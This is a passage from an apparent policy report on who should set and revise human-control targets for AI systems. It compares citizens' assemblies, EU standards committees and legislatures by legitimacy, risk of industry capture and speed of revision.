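Averaged over both ways of deciding, an assembly raised fairness by almost 1 point and acceptance by almost 0.6 when its advice was followed. When its advice was overturned, it raised fairness by about 0.5 and had no clear effect on acceptance. Whether politicians or voters overturned the advice made no significant difference. A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, adding about 1.5 points to fairness and 1.2 to acceptance. This fits both Landemore's view that an assembly needs a public vote behind it and Cammack's point about letting everybody take part.

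People with low trust in politicians accounted for most of the assembly's effect. That is encouraging, since they are probably the hardest to win over with an ordinary law.

Every respondent in the experiment saw the decision go against them, so an assembly whose advice prevailed must have disagreed with the respondent. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning that informed fellow citizens took the other side, rather than from seeing politicians respect the assembly. Ireland is also an unusual case, because its assemblies have dealt with abortion and same-sex marriage, and about two thirds of its voters had heard of the one that met from 2016 to 2018. Germann and colleagues cite research from Belgium and Northern Ireland that found mixed support for choosing decision-makers by lottery.

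Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, found that a government can lose support by convening an assembly and then ignoring its proposals. They gave 3,102 people in Belgium a story about transport policy in which the government adopted all, some or none of an assembly's proposals. Other respondents read about a government that made the same decisions without an assembly. Political support, which covered people's views of the government, the process and the outcome, tended to be higher with an assembly than without one if the government adopted all the proposals, and was lower if it adopted none.

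The Irish experiment found no such harm. One possible reason is that the Belgian measure included opinions of the government, which people may rate lower for wasting citizens' time. Another is that the overturned assembly in the Irish story had always agreed with the respondent, which may have consoled them. A council that calls an assembly and then doesn't act on its report can expect little benefit and may end up worse off. Snohomish's council runs this risk as long as it hasn't adopted its assembly's recommendations.

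Governments ignore a lot of advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite OECD figures for 55 citizens' assemblies and similar panels. Authorities implemented all of the recommendations in about 40% of cases, some in about 50% and none in about 10%. Germann and colleagues report that the French government rejected 53% of its climate convention's proposals and changed another 37%.

How a decision-maker presents a decision can also affect how readily people accept it. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 181 online workers on employment policies, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Some participants used a display that showed other people's positions and played recordings of them describing their experiences. Everyone then saw decisions they had opposed. Those who had used the display rated the decisions as more legitimate and reported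 trusting them more.

A legislature or regulator could use a similar display to explain a human-control target to the people who lost the argument. A company that had chosen the target to suit its own sales could do the same. The display might well raise acceptance in both cases, but it would not give the company the right to choose.

### Whom do people want in charge of AI?

None of these experiments covered AI, but before the Swiss assembly the EPFL AI Center surveyed 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland on how far they trusted various organisations to develop and use AI responsibly. Universities and research institutes came first, with high or very high trust from 57%, followed by the Swiss authorities with 42%. EU regulators and international organisations each got 27%, technology companies 10%, and social media companies barely 2%.

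The answers looked different when the survey asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI and its impacts:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Swiss government | 31% |
| Don't know | 27% |
| Independent oversight bodies, such as NGOs and expert committees | 17% |
| European Union | 8% |
| International organisations | 7% |
| Technology companies | 6% |

People may trust researchers to handle AI well without wanting independent experts to be in charge of it. Excluding "don't know" answers, roughly four in ten respondents picked the government and fewer than one in four picked independent bodies. Companies did badly on both questions, which fits the AI experts' preference for third-party risk thresholds. The Swiss survey didn't ask about human control either.

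The exact percentages may be unreliable because only about 10% of the people who received the questionnaire answered it. The organisers blame short deadlines and a technical subject that may have put off people who felt they knew too little. Those people could easily have different views. If 20% of the people who didn't reply would have chosen the government, its true share would be about 21%, not 31%.

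The survey also gives no basis for ranking the three routes. "Swiss government" could mean parliament, ministers or a regulator, and the reported answers did not include a citizens' assembly. Many people may not yet have a firm view for a target-setter to consider, since more than a quarter of respondents were undecided.

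## Which route is hardest for industry to capture?

Companies can influence a body that has legitimate authority to set targets. Suppose a county plans to have employees review 20% of its housing system's refusals, and the vendor would prefer 2%. The vendor holds the records of the system's mistakes, so it can choose which ones the county sees. If the county has no engineers, the vendor can lend some to help write the rule. It can pay for the public consultation or for research that officials will read. It can try to change the question from "how many refusals should a person review?" to "how can AI shorten the waiting list?". An official who hopes to work for the vendor one day also has a reason to stay on good terms with it. None of this requires a bribe, and some of the people involved may sincerely believe that 2% is enough.

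*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about industry influence on AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, the capture of academic research in 10 and the management of information in 9. These counts reflect what the experts worried about and don't measure how often capture happened. The interviews also took place before AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on elections.

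The number of committee members who work for industry is easy to count but can't show much about capture by itself, because companies know how their systems work and a committee without them would probably write worse rules. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Roughly, anyone who alleges capture should say what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it toward what the industry wanted and that the industry's own efforts caused the shift.

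Good evidence that industry had captured the European standard on human oversight would be drafts in which "a person shall review" became "a person should review", along with company comments asking for the change and poor reasons for accepting it. Outsiders can't easily look for this because CEN and CENELEC share their working documents only with participating bodies.

### Who writes the European standards

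*Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, gives the best-known count of who sits on JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI Act's standards. The group, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, identified 143 members. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

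CEN and CENELEC don't publish a membership list, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. It added others who appeared in colleagues' posts or conference profiles, and it couldn't confirm every person's membership. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies would be 39% if none of the 57 unidentified experts worked for one, and about 68% if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that some groups report their membership more than others. That seems doubtful, because consultants, unlike civil servants, can win business by advertising a seat on the committee.

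The European Commission has given two different answers on whether industry has a majority among the experts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it accepted that industry did and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. A year later, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The Commission relied on a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025, and gave no response rate.

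Both counts could be roughly right, depending on how they classify consultants. Company employees alone made up 38% of the people on the campaigners' list. A freelance consultant might tick "independent" on a questionnaire even if a software company pays for her time. The committee's rules don't require her to name her clients publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether she should count as industry.

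Who does the work may matter more than the total. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said drafting often begins with an open call for text, so a company with an existing internal policy can supply the starting point.

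Groups without that experience start at a disadvantage. One nonprofit participant needed nine months to get access to the documents. Unions and consumer groups receive EU money for standards work, but they have no vote. The European Trade Union Confederation gets an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not only those on AI.

Several of these accounts are anonymous, and they come from an organisation with a position to defend. But they describe how companies could influence a text, which a headcount can't show.

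### A standard that industry didn't get

The dispute over quality management comes closest to the evidence Carpenter and Moss would want. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already covered how an organisation should manage its AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. According to an expert who worked on both committees, large technology companies and US participants pushed hard for Europe to adopt the standard.

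The international standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard's meaning, an employer could weigh the harm of wrongly rejecting job applicants against the money it saves by employing fewer recruiters. Experts on the European committee objected, and the Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. The committee then went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and replacing the rest.

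In this case industry pursued a clear aim and mostly failed, even though its employees were numerous and held the editor's post. But the argument hurt everyone else by holding up work on quality management for more than a year. Some participants suspected companies of delaying on purpose, which would be very hard to prove. Whatever the motive, a company that dislikes a rule gains from each month the rule doesn't apply, and the lack of finished standards was one reason the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

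### The Commission as a check

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the committee to follow rules like those for the European Commission's expert groups, with public affiliations, balanced membership and declarations of interest. The Commission replied that expert-group members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and that applying this requirement to the committee would exclude companies that develop AI, along with their technical knowledge.

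That is a reasonable objection to banning people with conflicts of interest, but not to naming them. A committee could publish each expert's employer and main clients and still let every expert take part. The Commission's stated concerns about publication were personal data, copyright and the possible effect on the standards bodies' business model.

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and standards go through a meaningful review before it approves them. She therefore found no maladministration, but she suggested ways for the Commission to press the bodies for more openness. Her finding covers how the Commission supervises the process and doesn't settle whether companies have too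 much influence inside JTC 21.

The Commission's review looks stronger than usual. For earlier standards, it paid the consultancy Ernst & Young, which also has people on JTC 21, to check drafts. For the AI Act, the Commission decided to use its own staff. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. If the Commission still approves a weak standard, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object.

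A reviewer can only check a standard against the EU AI Act, and for most systems Article 14 doesn't specify how much human oversight is needed. Suppose companies persuaded the standards committee to remove a requirement that people review at least 10% of refusals. The remaining text might still comply with the Act, in which case the reviewer would find nothing wrong.

The Commission could instead write the requirements itself. The Act allows it to issue "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. Its officials work under conflict-of-interest and access-to-documents rules that don't bind a private committee, and they answer to an elected Parliament. But the companies would lobby the officials instead, and officials who lacked technical knowledge would have to get much of it from the same companies. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications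 at that stage and would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

### Money in legislatures

Companies spend openly to influence legislatures. Meta disclosed about $26 million in US federal lobbying for 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about $3 million each. Much more money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections that year.

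AI companies don't all want the same thing. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. But a legislator who depends on Anthropic's money may find it awkward to support a human-control target that the company dislikes.

Leading the Future's first named target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for the most capable AI models. Spending against a candidate can influence other lawmakers even if the candidate wins, because they learn that sponsoring a similar bill could make them targets too. This influence would leave little trace in voting records, because bills that lawmakers are afraid to introduce never come to a vote.

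In 2025 California's Legislature passed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire workers. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed limits on the use of AI in firing people and in patient care, according to CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026). Industry opposition may therefore have delayed protection for workers by a year without preventing it.

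The governor's veto has so far stopped California from requiring a person on board driverless trucks. The companies lost by wide margins in both houses, but they then needed to persuade only the governor, so the Legislature's size didn't protect the bill. Newsom also had reasons of his own, such as his trust in the DMV, so his agreement with the companies doesn't show that they caused his decision. Unions were also lobbying for the bill.

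Washington State passed narrow AI rules in 2026 but not broad ones. One new law bars medical insurers from denying a patient coverage solely on the basis of an AI assessment. A bill on high-risk decisions, including hiring and criminal justice, died before a floor vote in either chamber. GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* reports that technology companies opposed the broad bills more strongly. But panellists at an event on the task force's final report said that the public had also shown less interest in those bills, because the harm was harder to see. Industry pressure and public indifference would each produce this pattern, so we can't tell from the outcome alone which was responsible.

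State lawmakers also face pressure from the federal government. Utah lawmakers withdrew a bill on the most capable AI models after the Trump administration sent them a critical memo, and Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a softer one.

Legislatures are probably the easiest of the three routes for a company to influence with money. But outsiders also have the best chance of noticing that influence there, because they can look up donations, lobbying reports and votes. To do the same for JTC 21, a journalist would first have to find out who its members are.

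### Washington's task force

Washington's Legislature tried another approach in 2024, when it created a task force with seats for both industry and labour. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General lists 19 members, including four legislators, a police chief, a computer scientist and several state officials. One member represented organised labour, and five worked for companies or trade associations: Microsoft, Salesforce, and associations for technology, retail and hospitality. The Salesforce employee held the seat for the LGBTQ+ community, so four of the five held industry seats.

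At its last meeting, on 24 April 2026, the task force adopted only two recommendations, as the Washington State Office of the Attorney General confirms. They called for a permanent advisory body on AI and for regulation of companion chatbots. Citizen Portal's *AI task force backs standing advisory body* (2026), a summary written by AI, reports that members voted down three others, two of which concerned labour:

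- **Notice to unions.** Labour organisations would have had six months' notice of consequential changes involving generative AI. Objectors cited the cost and the operational burden.
- **Bargaining rights.** Public employees would have had stronger rights to bargain over the adoption of AI. Objectors warned of large new costs and a conflict with management rights.

Both proposals would have given employees more say before an AI system took over part of their work, which may be when it matters most, though neither was itself a human-control target.

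At a meeting two weeks earlier, opponents had argued that bargaining could delay tools that save money, such as AI that finds leaks faster. Some members also complained that the proposal cited no evidence and didn't define when an employer would have to bargain, according to Citizen Portal's *Task force debates extending bargaining rights when AI affects wages and evaluations* (2026). That was a fair criticism of the drafting, and a member with no ties to industry could have made it.

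The table shows whether the five industry members could have decided the results, assuming that they all attended and voted no, and that a simple majority of the votes cast was enough.

| Recommendation | Vote (yes–no) | Without the five industry votes |
|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice to unions | 8–9 | 8–4, passes |
| Guidance on data centres | 6–10 | 6–5, passes |
| Bargaining rights | 3–12 | 3–7, fails |

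On these assumptions, industry votes could have caused the notice requirement's defeat, but the bargaining proposal would have failed without them. The tallies call for some caution because the summary gives the wrong day of the week for the meeting and doesn't record how each member voted.

At least seven people from outside industry must have voted against bargaining rights, perhaps because government is an employer too. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1622* describes a bill that would have made public employers bargain over any adoption of AI that affects wages, hours or other working conditions. GeekWire's *AI bargaining bill returns as Washington lawmakers weigh new rules* reports that city officials as well as business groups opposed the bill, which passed the House but stalled in the Senate. A public body that sets targets for its own use of AI may want to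 keep them low even if no vendor encourages it to, because human reviewers cost it money.

The permanent advisory body also became weaker during drafting. An earlier version called it an oversight body, and a member of the public told the task force that the change watered down its power.

### Citizens who are hard to buy

The political theorist Samuel Bagg argues in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022) that the best reason to choose people by lottery is to protect decisions from powerful groups. A company can't spend years befriending the members of a citizens' assembly, because nobody knows who they will be. The members don't need campaign money or re-election. They go back to their ordinary jobs after they report, so a company gets little lasting benefit from winning them over.

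Bagg prefers to give citizens chosen by lot narrow oversight tasks rather than the job of writing a country's laws. If they had broad powers and an open agenda, they would depend heavily on staff and experts, and companies would have much more to gain from influencing those people. On this view, an assembly deciding whether it is enough to review 2% of a housing system's refusals should be fairly safe from capture, and safer than one deciding how the county should use AI.

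A company can still influence an assembly through the people who choose the question, invite the speakers, write the briefing papers and find the money. A vendor with as much control over the subject as Snohomish's facilitators had could leave human review off the agenda. A company can also reach every member in an hour through one persuasive speaker.

The voting rule matters as well. Under Snohomish's 80% threshold, a company that wanted to stop a limit on error rates had to convince only 6 of the 29 members, rather than the 15 it would have needed under simple majority rule.

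### Forums run by AI companies

AI companies have run several public exercises of their own. These are a useful extreme case because the company that would have to follow the advice also chose the question and paid for the exercise.

Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in October 2023, where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, provided users know about it. Meta published the results and said they would inform its work, but it didn't promise to follow them, and it is hard to trace any particular change in its products to the forum.

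OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to develop ways of asking the public how AI should behave. The grants produced prototypes and led OpenAI to set up a team to continue the work. Public input had a more direct effect in August 2025, after OpenAI had asked roughly 1,000 people around the world for their views on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI changed parts that people disagreed with but declined some of the other changes their answers suggested.

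Anthropic went further in one respect by training a model on the public's answers. In 2023 it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting "public constitution" overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and did about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic didn't adopt the public constitution for its commercial models, but in 2024 it used one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, for Claude 3.

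The three exercises led to some edits to a policy document, one principle in a commercial model, and a set of published opinions. The companies had limited the discussion mostly to how an AI system should treat its users, and nobody asked the participants how many jobs or decisions should stay with people. The companies also kept the power to choose which answers to use. They therefore had no need to manipulate the participants, and none of this suggests that they did. The participants may well have said exactly what they thought.

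Citizens chosen by lottery are therefore probably harder for companies to influence than standards writers or legislators, provided that someone with no stake in the answer chooses the question and the speakers and pays for the assembly. A city that wants to save money on reviewers has almost as much of a stake as a vendor.

Even when an assembly is well run, companies can still lobby the council or legislature that has to adopt its target. The organisers can make any resulting changes more visible by getting the council to promise, before the assembly meets, to hold a public vote on each recommendation by a fixed date. If the assembly then recommends that people review 20% of refusals and the council settles on 2%, residents will at least know which councillors voted for the lower figure.

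## Which route can revise a target as AI changes?

A council that has employees review 20% of its AI housing system's refusals chose that figure for the current version. Next year's version may make half as many mistakes, which might justify a lower figure, or it may explain its refusals so persuasively that reviewers stop disagreeing with it, which might justify a higher one. Either change would be a good reason to reconsider the 20%.

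How often this happens depends partly on how quickly AI improves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a small team spend 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team estimated that the company's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This figure is rough. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

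The EU took 38 months to turn its proposal for the AI Act into law. At twice the earlier pace, AI would advance as far in that time as it used to in more than six years. At 1.4 times the pace, the equivalent is about four and a half years. (METR studied what one company's models can do. Banks, hospitals and councils may hand decisions over to AI much more slowly than the models improve.)

### The standards committee's shortcut

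The European Commission requested standards for the AI Act in May 2023. They were due by August 2025, according to Adam Leon Smith. He blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requests for standards in areas with no established practice. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the Commission mainly blamed a shortage of technical expertise. At that time, the committee expected to release its draft on human oversight for public comment on 23 January 2026. The German standards institute published it in August.

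CEN and CENELEC had already tried to speed up the development of standards. In October 2025 their technical boards asked the committee to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that if a draft passed its public enquiry, the national bodies would skip the usual formal vote on the final text. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the committee would then deal with any enquiry comments in the next version.

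This saves time by publishing the first version with known problems. Suppose a trade union points out that a draft would let one person oversee 500 hiring decisions an hour. If enough countries approve the draft anyway, the drafters leave the union's comment for the second version. Meanwhile, companies could rely on the first version if the Commission cited it. The small drafting group is also a concern, because the experts already active are often those whose employers pay for their time.

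CEN-CENELEC describes the measures as exceptional and temporary. The working groups still see each draft before the enquiry, anyone can still comment, and work on the next version is supposed to begin immediately after publication. The national bodies can still reject a draft, as they did with the one on quality management in January 2026. But none of these safeguards sets a date for finishing the second version. Leon Smith notes that the revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and suspects that AI is harder to standardise than cement.

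A standard that leaves the level of human control open needs less revision. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some legal uncertainty is useful because companies, auditors and regulators learn what a vague requirement should mean by trying to apply it, and warns that fixing the rules too early would cut this learning short. That seems right for test methods, but if the level itself is left open, a provider can go from reviewing 20% of refusals to 2% without the agreement of anyone outside the company.

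### How fast can a legislature change its mind?

The EU amended the AI Act much faster than it had passed the original. The Commission proposed the changes, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. They came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), six days before the duties for many high-risk systems would have started. The approaching date probably explains much of the speed.

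The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays in the standards and in the appointment of national authorities as reasons for postponing those duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed areas, such as hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards and other support were ready, or by a set date at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, which seems wiser because, under the Commission's plan, a company with employees on the standards committee would have gained if they worked slowly. Companies may still hope for another postponement, since the dates have already moved once.

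The same law also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the package, so a legislature can loosen or tighten rules quickly. But the victims of such images are easy to identify and few people will defend the systems in public, whereas a gradual decline in human control may never produce a scandal that forces lawmakers to act.

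A new or stricter duty may also not apply to systems already in use. If a company lawfully sells even one copy of a hiring tool before the duties start, it can generally keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Because companies update AI products often, many tools will probably lose this exemption within a few years. But the rule gives companies a reason to describe their updates as minor.

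Lawmakers can save time by delegating the power to update a law's details to another body. The AI Act lets the Commission change the list of high-risk uses, and so decide where the human-oversight duties in Article 14 apply. The change becomes law unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

The Commission has no general power to change what Article 14 requires. If it wanted three people instead of two to confirm a biometric match, or a minimum share of refusals for people to review, it would have to propose a new law. The Digital Omnibus does let it limit the oversight duties for AI in some regulated products, where the law on those products gives at least equivalent protection. For these products, the Commission can therefore relax the Act's oversight duty but can't make it stricter. (Machinery has a separate arrangement. The Commission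 must write requirements based on the Act's, including those on human oversight, into the machinery law.)

The Act's scheduled reviews have a similar gap. As adopted in 2024, it requires the Commission to review the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, but to evaluate the whole Act only by August 2029 and every four years after that. By the first full evaluation, the oversight duties will have applied to hiring tools for 20 months. If the Commission finds that people need to review more decisions, Parliament and the Council will then have to approve the changes.

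### Standing assemblies

Snohomish's assembly met on three weekends, but about ten months passed between the council's vote to hold it and the first session. The council has apparently not yet adopted any of the members' recommendations. If the members had set an error limit for the housing system, revising that limit would have meant finding new money, a new organiser and new members.

A permanent body avoids some of this. The parliament of East Belgium, a small German-speaking region, set one up in 2019. A citizens' council of 24 people, who serve for 18 months, chooses topics and calls a separate assembly to discuss each one. Politicians must respond to the recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any of them, and the council tracks what follows. Paris has had a permanent assembly of 100 residents since 2021. It wrote measures on homelessness that the city council adopted in 2024.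 Brussels has had a permanent climate assembly since 2023. New members take over for each round, and some of the old ones stay on to check what the government does with their proposals.

Citizens' assemblies are best known for making new proposals, and there is no prominent case of one returning to a numerical limit and changing it. But East Belgium's permanent citizens' council could arrange this fairly easily. It could find out whether an agency had kept to a 20% target, hear why if it hadn't, and call an assembly to reconsider the figure. Companies could lobby the council more easily than a one-off assembly because they would know whom to approach, but its members' 18-month terms limit how much companies could gain.

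Taiwan went from public deliberation to law in about four months. In March 2024, after texting 200,000 randomly chosen people, its digital ministry brought about 450 of them together online for a day to discuss false and misleading information, including scam advertisements made with AI. An automated moderator helped run the small-group discussions. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements. The government was already looking for a way to tackle scams, so the assembly may have helped the law pass rather than prompted it.

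| Process | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU standard on human oversight | Request, May 2023 | Public draft, August 2026 | 39, unfinished |
| EU standard on quality management | Request, May 2023 | Official citation, October 2026 | 41 |
| AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Signature, June 2024 | 38 |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 |
| California's driverless-truck rules | First draft, August 2024 | Approval, April 2026 | 20 |
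| Snohomish's assembly | Council vote, July 2025 | Report, July 2026 | 12, advice only |
| Taiwan's assembly and anti-fraud law | Assembly, March 2024 | Law passed, July 2024 | 4 |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, since Taiwan's four months exclude preparation for the assembly and Snohomish's twelve months didn't lead to a rule. Still, the two quickest changes came from legislatures that already wanted to act. A regulator with the power to change one number should be faster than a legislature that has to reopen a whole law, but California's vehicle regulator took 20 months, and the EU hasn't given anyone that power for human oversight.

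### Letting AI agents deliberate

AI might make public deliberation faster. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that stand in for members of the public. Each agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. After each round, another AI system redrafts the policy. If this worked well, a regulator could consult thousands of people about a target within days of learning that a regulated AI system had changed.

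In the main experiment, 746 Americans divided a budget among four AI safety priorities using three methods. They themselves joined a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent to speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they took part directly, 6.9 with an agent and 6.1 with the single system.

Anthis and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from the most favourable of their three measures of satisfaction. By the published effect sizes, the agents closed about 58% of the satisfaction gap when participants compared the three methods directly, and about 40% in the ratings they gave during the process. Participants didn't discuss anything with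 other people, so the experiment can't show how the agents compare with a citizens' assembly. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other humans.

The agents' influence depended on more than the views they represented. In almost 6,000 simulated discussions, people got a budget closer to the one they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were built on one of Anthropic's models. A vendor that knew this could use it to lower a human-control target, and 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about this sort of manipulation.

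In an earlier test with open-ended questions, all the discussions ended at the first opportunity because the agents already agreed. People who disagree about whether claimants deserve a human decision are unlikely to agree so easily, so agreement among their agents might only mean that the wording was vague. Asking for a number would help. Each agent could submit the share of refusals that its person wants staff to review, and the median could become the target. Long messages would then bring little advantage, but the process would be close to an ordinary survey.

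It is also odd to use AI agents to decide how much say people should keep. In RAND's terms, the agents would settle the outcome, and the system that drafts the policy would have a good deal of agenda control. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not replace it. One reasonable use would be to have agents gather objections to a proposed change in a target and pass them to the people who decide.

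More modest tools carry risks too. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, expects AI translation, explanations and summaries to let far more people take part. But automatic summaries tend to lose unusual views, and participants can't easily check whether a summary reflects what they wrote. If 200 of 10,000 comments describe how a benefits system fails people who fill in forms by hand, a summary might reduce them to "concerns about accuracy". Weinberg would bar a tool from public use unless independent tests showed that it preserves minority views as well as human summarisers do. Most public bodies lack the staff to run or even commission such tests.

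Faster deliberation wouldn't have saved Snohomish much time, and the members' discussions were where people changed their minds.

### When a target is too easy to change

A body that can revise a target quickly can also lower it whenever it becomes inconvenient. Suppose a benefits office refuses 5,000 claims a year and has enough staff to review 1,000 of them, which meets its target of 20%. Refusals then grow by 30% a year while staffing stays the same. If the body lets the office lower the target each year to what its staff can manage, the target will be about 5% after five years. Each reduction will have looked like a sensible response to the workload, but nobody will have decided that 5% is the right amount of human control.

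The EU's postponement looks a little like this, since lawmakers put off the oversight duties just before they were due to start. Lawmakers insisted they weren't lowering protection, and the text of Article 14 is unchanged. But a job applicant whom an AI system rejects in 2027 may have less protection than lawmakers promised in 2024.

Easy revision can also make a target follow elections instead of evidence. In 2016, the US Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring at least two crew members on most trains. Three years earlier, a runaway oil train operated by one person had killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The agency admitted it had no conclusive data on whether one-person crews were less safe. In 2019, after a change of president, it withdrew the proposal and tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal court overturned that decision in 2021. After another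 change of president, the agency proposed a two-person rule again in 2022 and adopted it, with exceptions, in 2024. Railroads then challenged the rule in court.

Some of this back and forth is legitimate. The data didn't settle the question, so the choice depended on how much risk and cost people would accept, and voters had changed the government, though few can have been voting on train crews. Change can also be slow even when an agency already has the power to make it. Most large railroads already met the minimum, largely because of their union contracts, yet adopting it took eight years.

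### Triggers, expiry dates and one-way rules

A review trigger helps prevent neglect, because someone must review the target on the set date, or after the measured event, even when no one is campaigning about it. It also helps the setter resist constant pressure to lower the target, if the setter agrees not to reconsider it between triggers.

It matters a great deal who decides whether the event has happened. AI companies use capability thresholds as their own triggers for more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So a company and an outside reviewer with access to private data can read the same evidence differently. A vendor that had to report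 when its own system triggered a review of human control would have a strong reason to interpret the trigger narrowly.

Triggers based on AI test scores may also stop working. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. It is probably safer to base triggers on measures from inside the institution that uses the AI, such as how often staff override it, how long they spend on each case and how many reviewers are left.

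Even simple counts are unreliable when there are few cases. Suppose a panel hears 100 cases a year, overrides the AI system in 4% of them on average, and has to review its target if overrides fall by half. By chance alone, it would record two or fewer overrides in about 23% of years. With 1,000 cases a year, chance would almost never halve the number. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review, so a small panel might accept that rate of false alarms, but it shouldn't automatically change its target whenever overrides halve.

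A sunset clause goes further than a trigger by ending a rule on a set date unless somebody renews it. Its effect depends on which rule expires. If a legislature is too busy or divided to act, human review ends when the requirement for it expires, but returns when the expiring rule is a permission to use AI without review. California's second truck bill had a similar default. The Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act also have a five-year limit, but they renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so the limit will probably have little effect.

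Lawmakers can also make a target harder to loosen than to tighten. Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory that renews its pollution permit generally can't get a weaker limit than it had before, with exceptions, including one for some kinds of new information. The European Parliament and Council used a milder version in the Digital Omnibus, which lets the Commission limit the AI Act's duties for a product only if the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission judges what counts as equivalent protection, but Parliament or the Council can block its decision.

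A complete ban on loosening targets for human control would be a mistake. If an AI system became far better than doctors at reading a certain kind of scan, a rule that a doctor must always be able to overrule it could lead to deaths. People who know they can never relax a target may also set it too low initially. A better rule would let a simple majority raise the target but require two votes, six months apart, to lower it, with the results of a trial published in between. The delay would do some harm each time the loosening turned out to be right, and for medical scans the harm could be great enough to justify a shorter wait.

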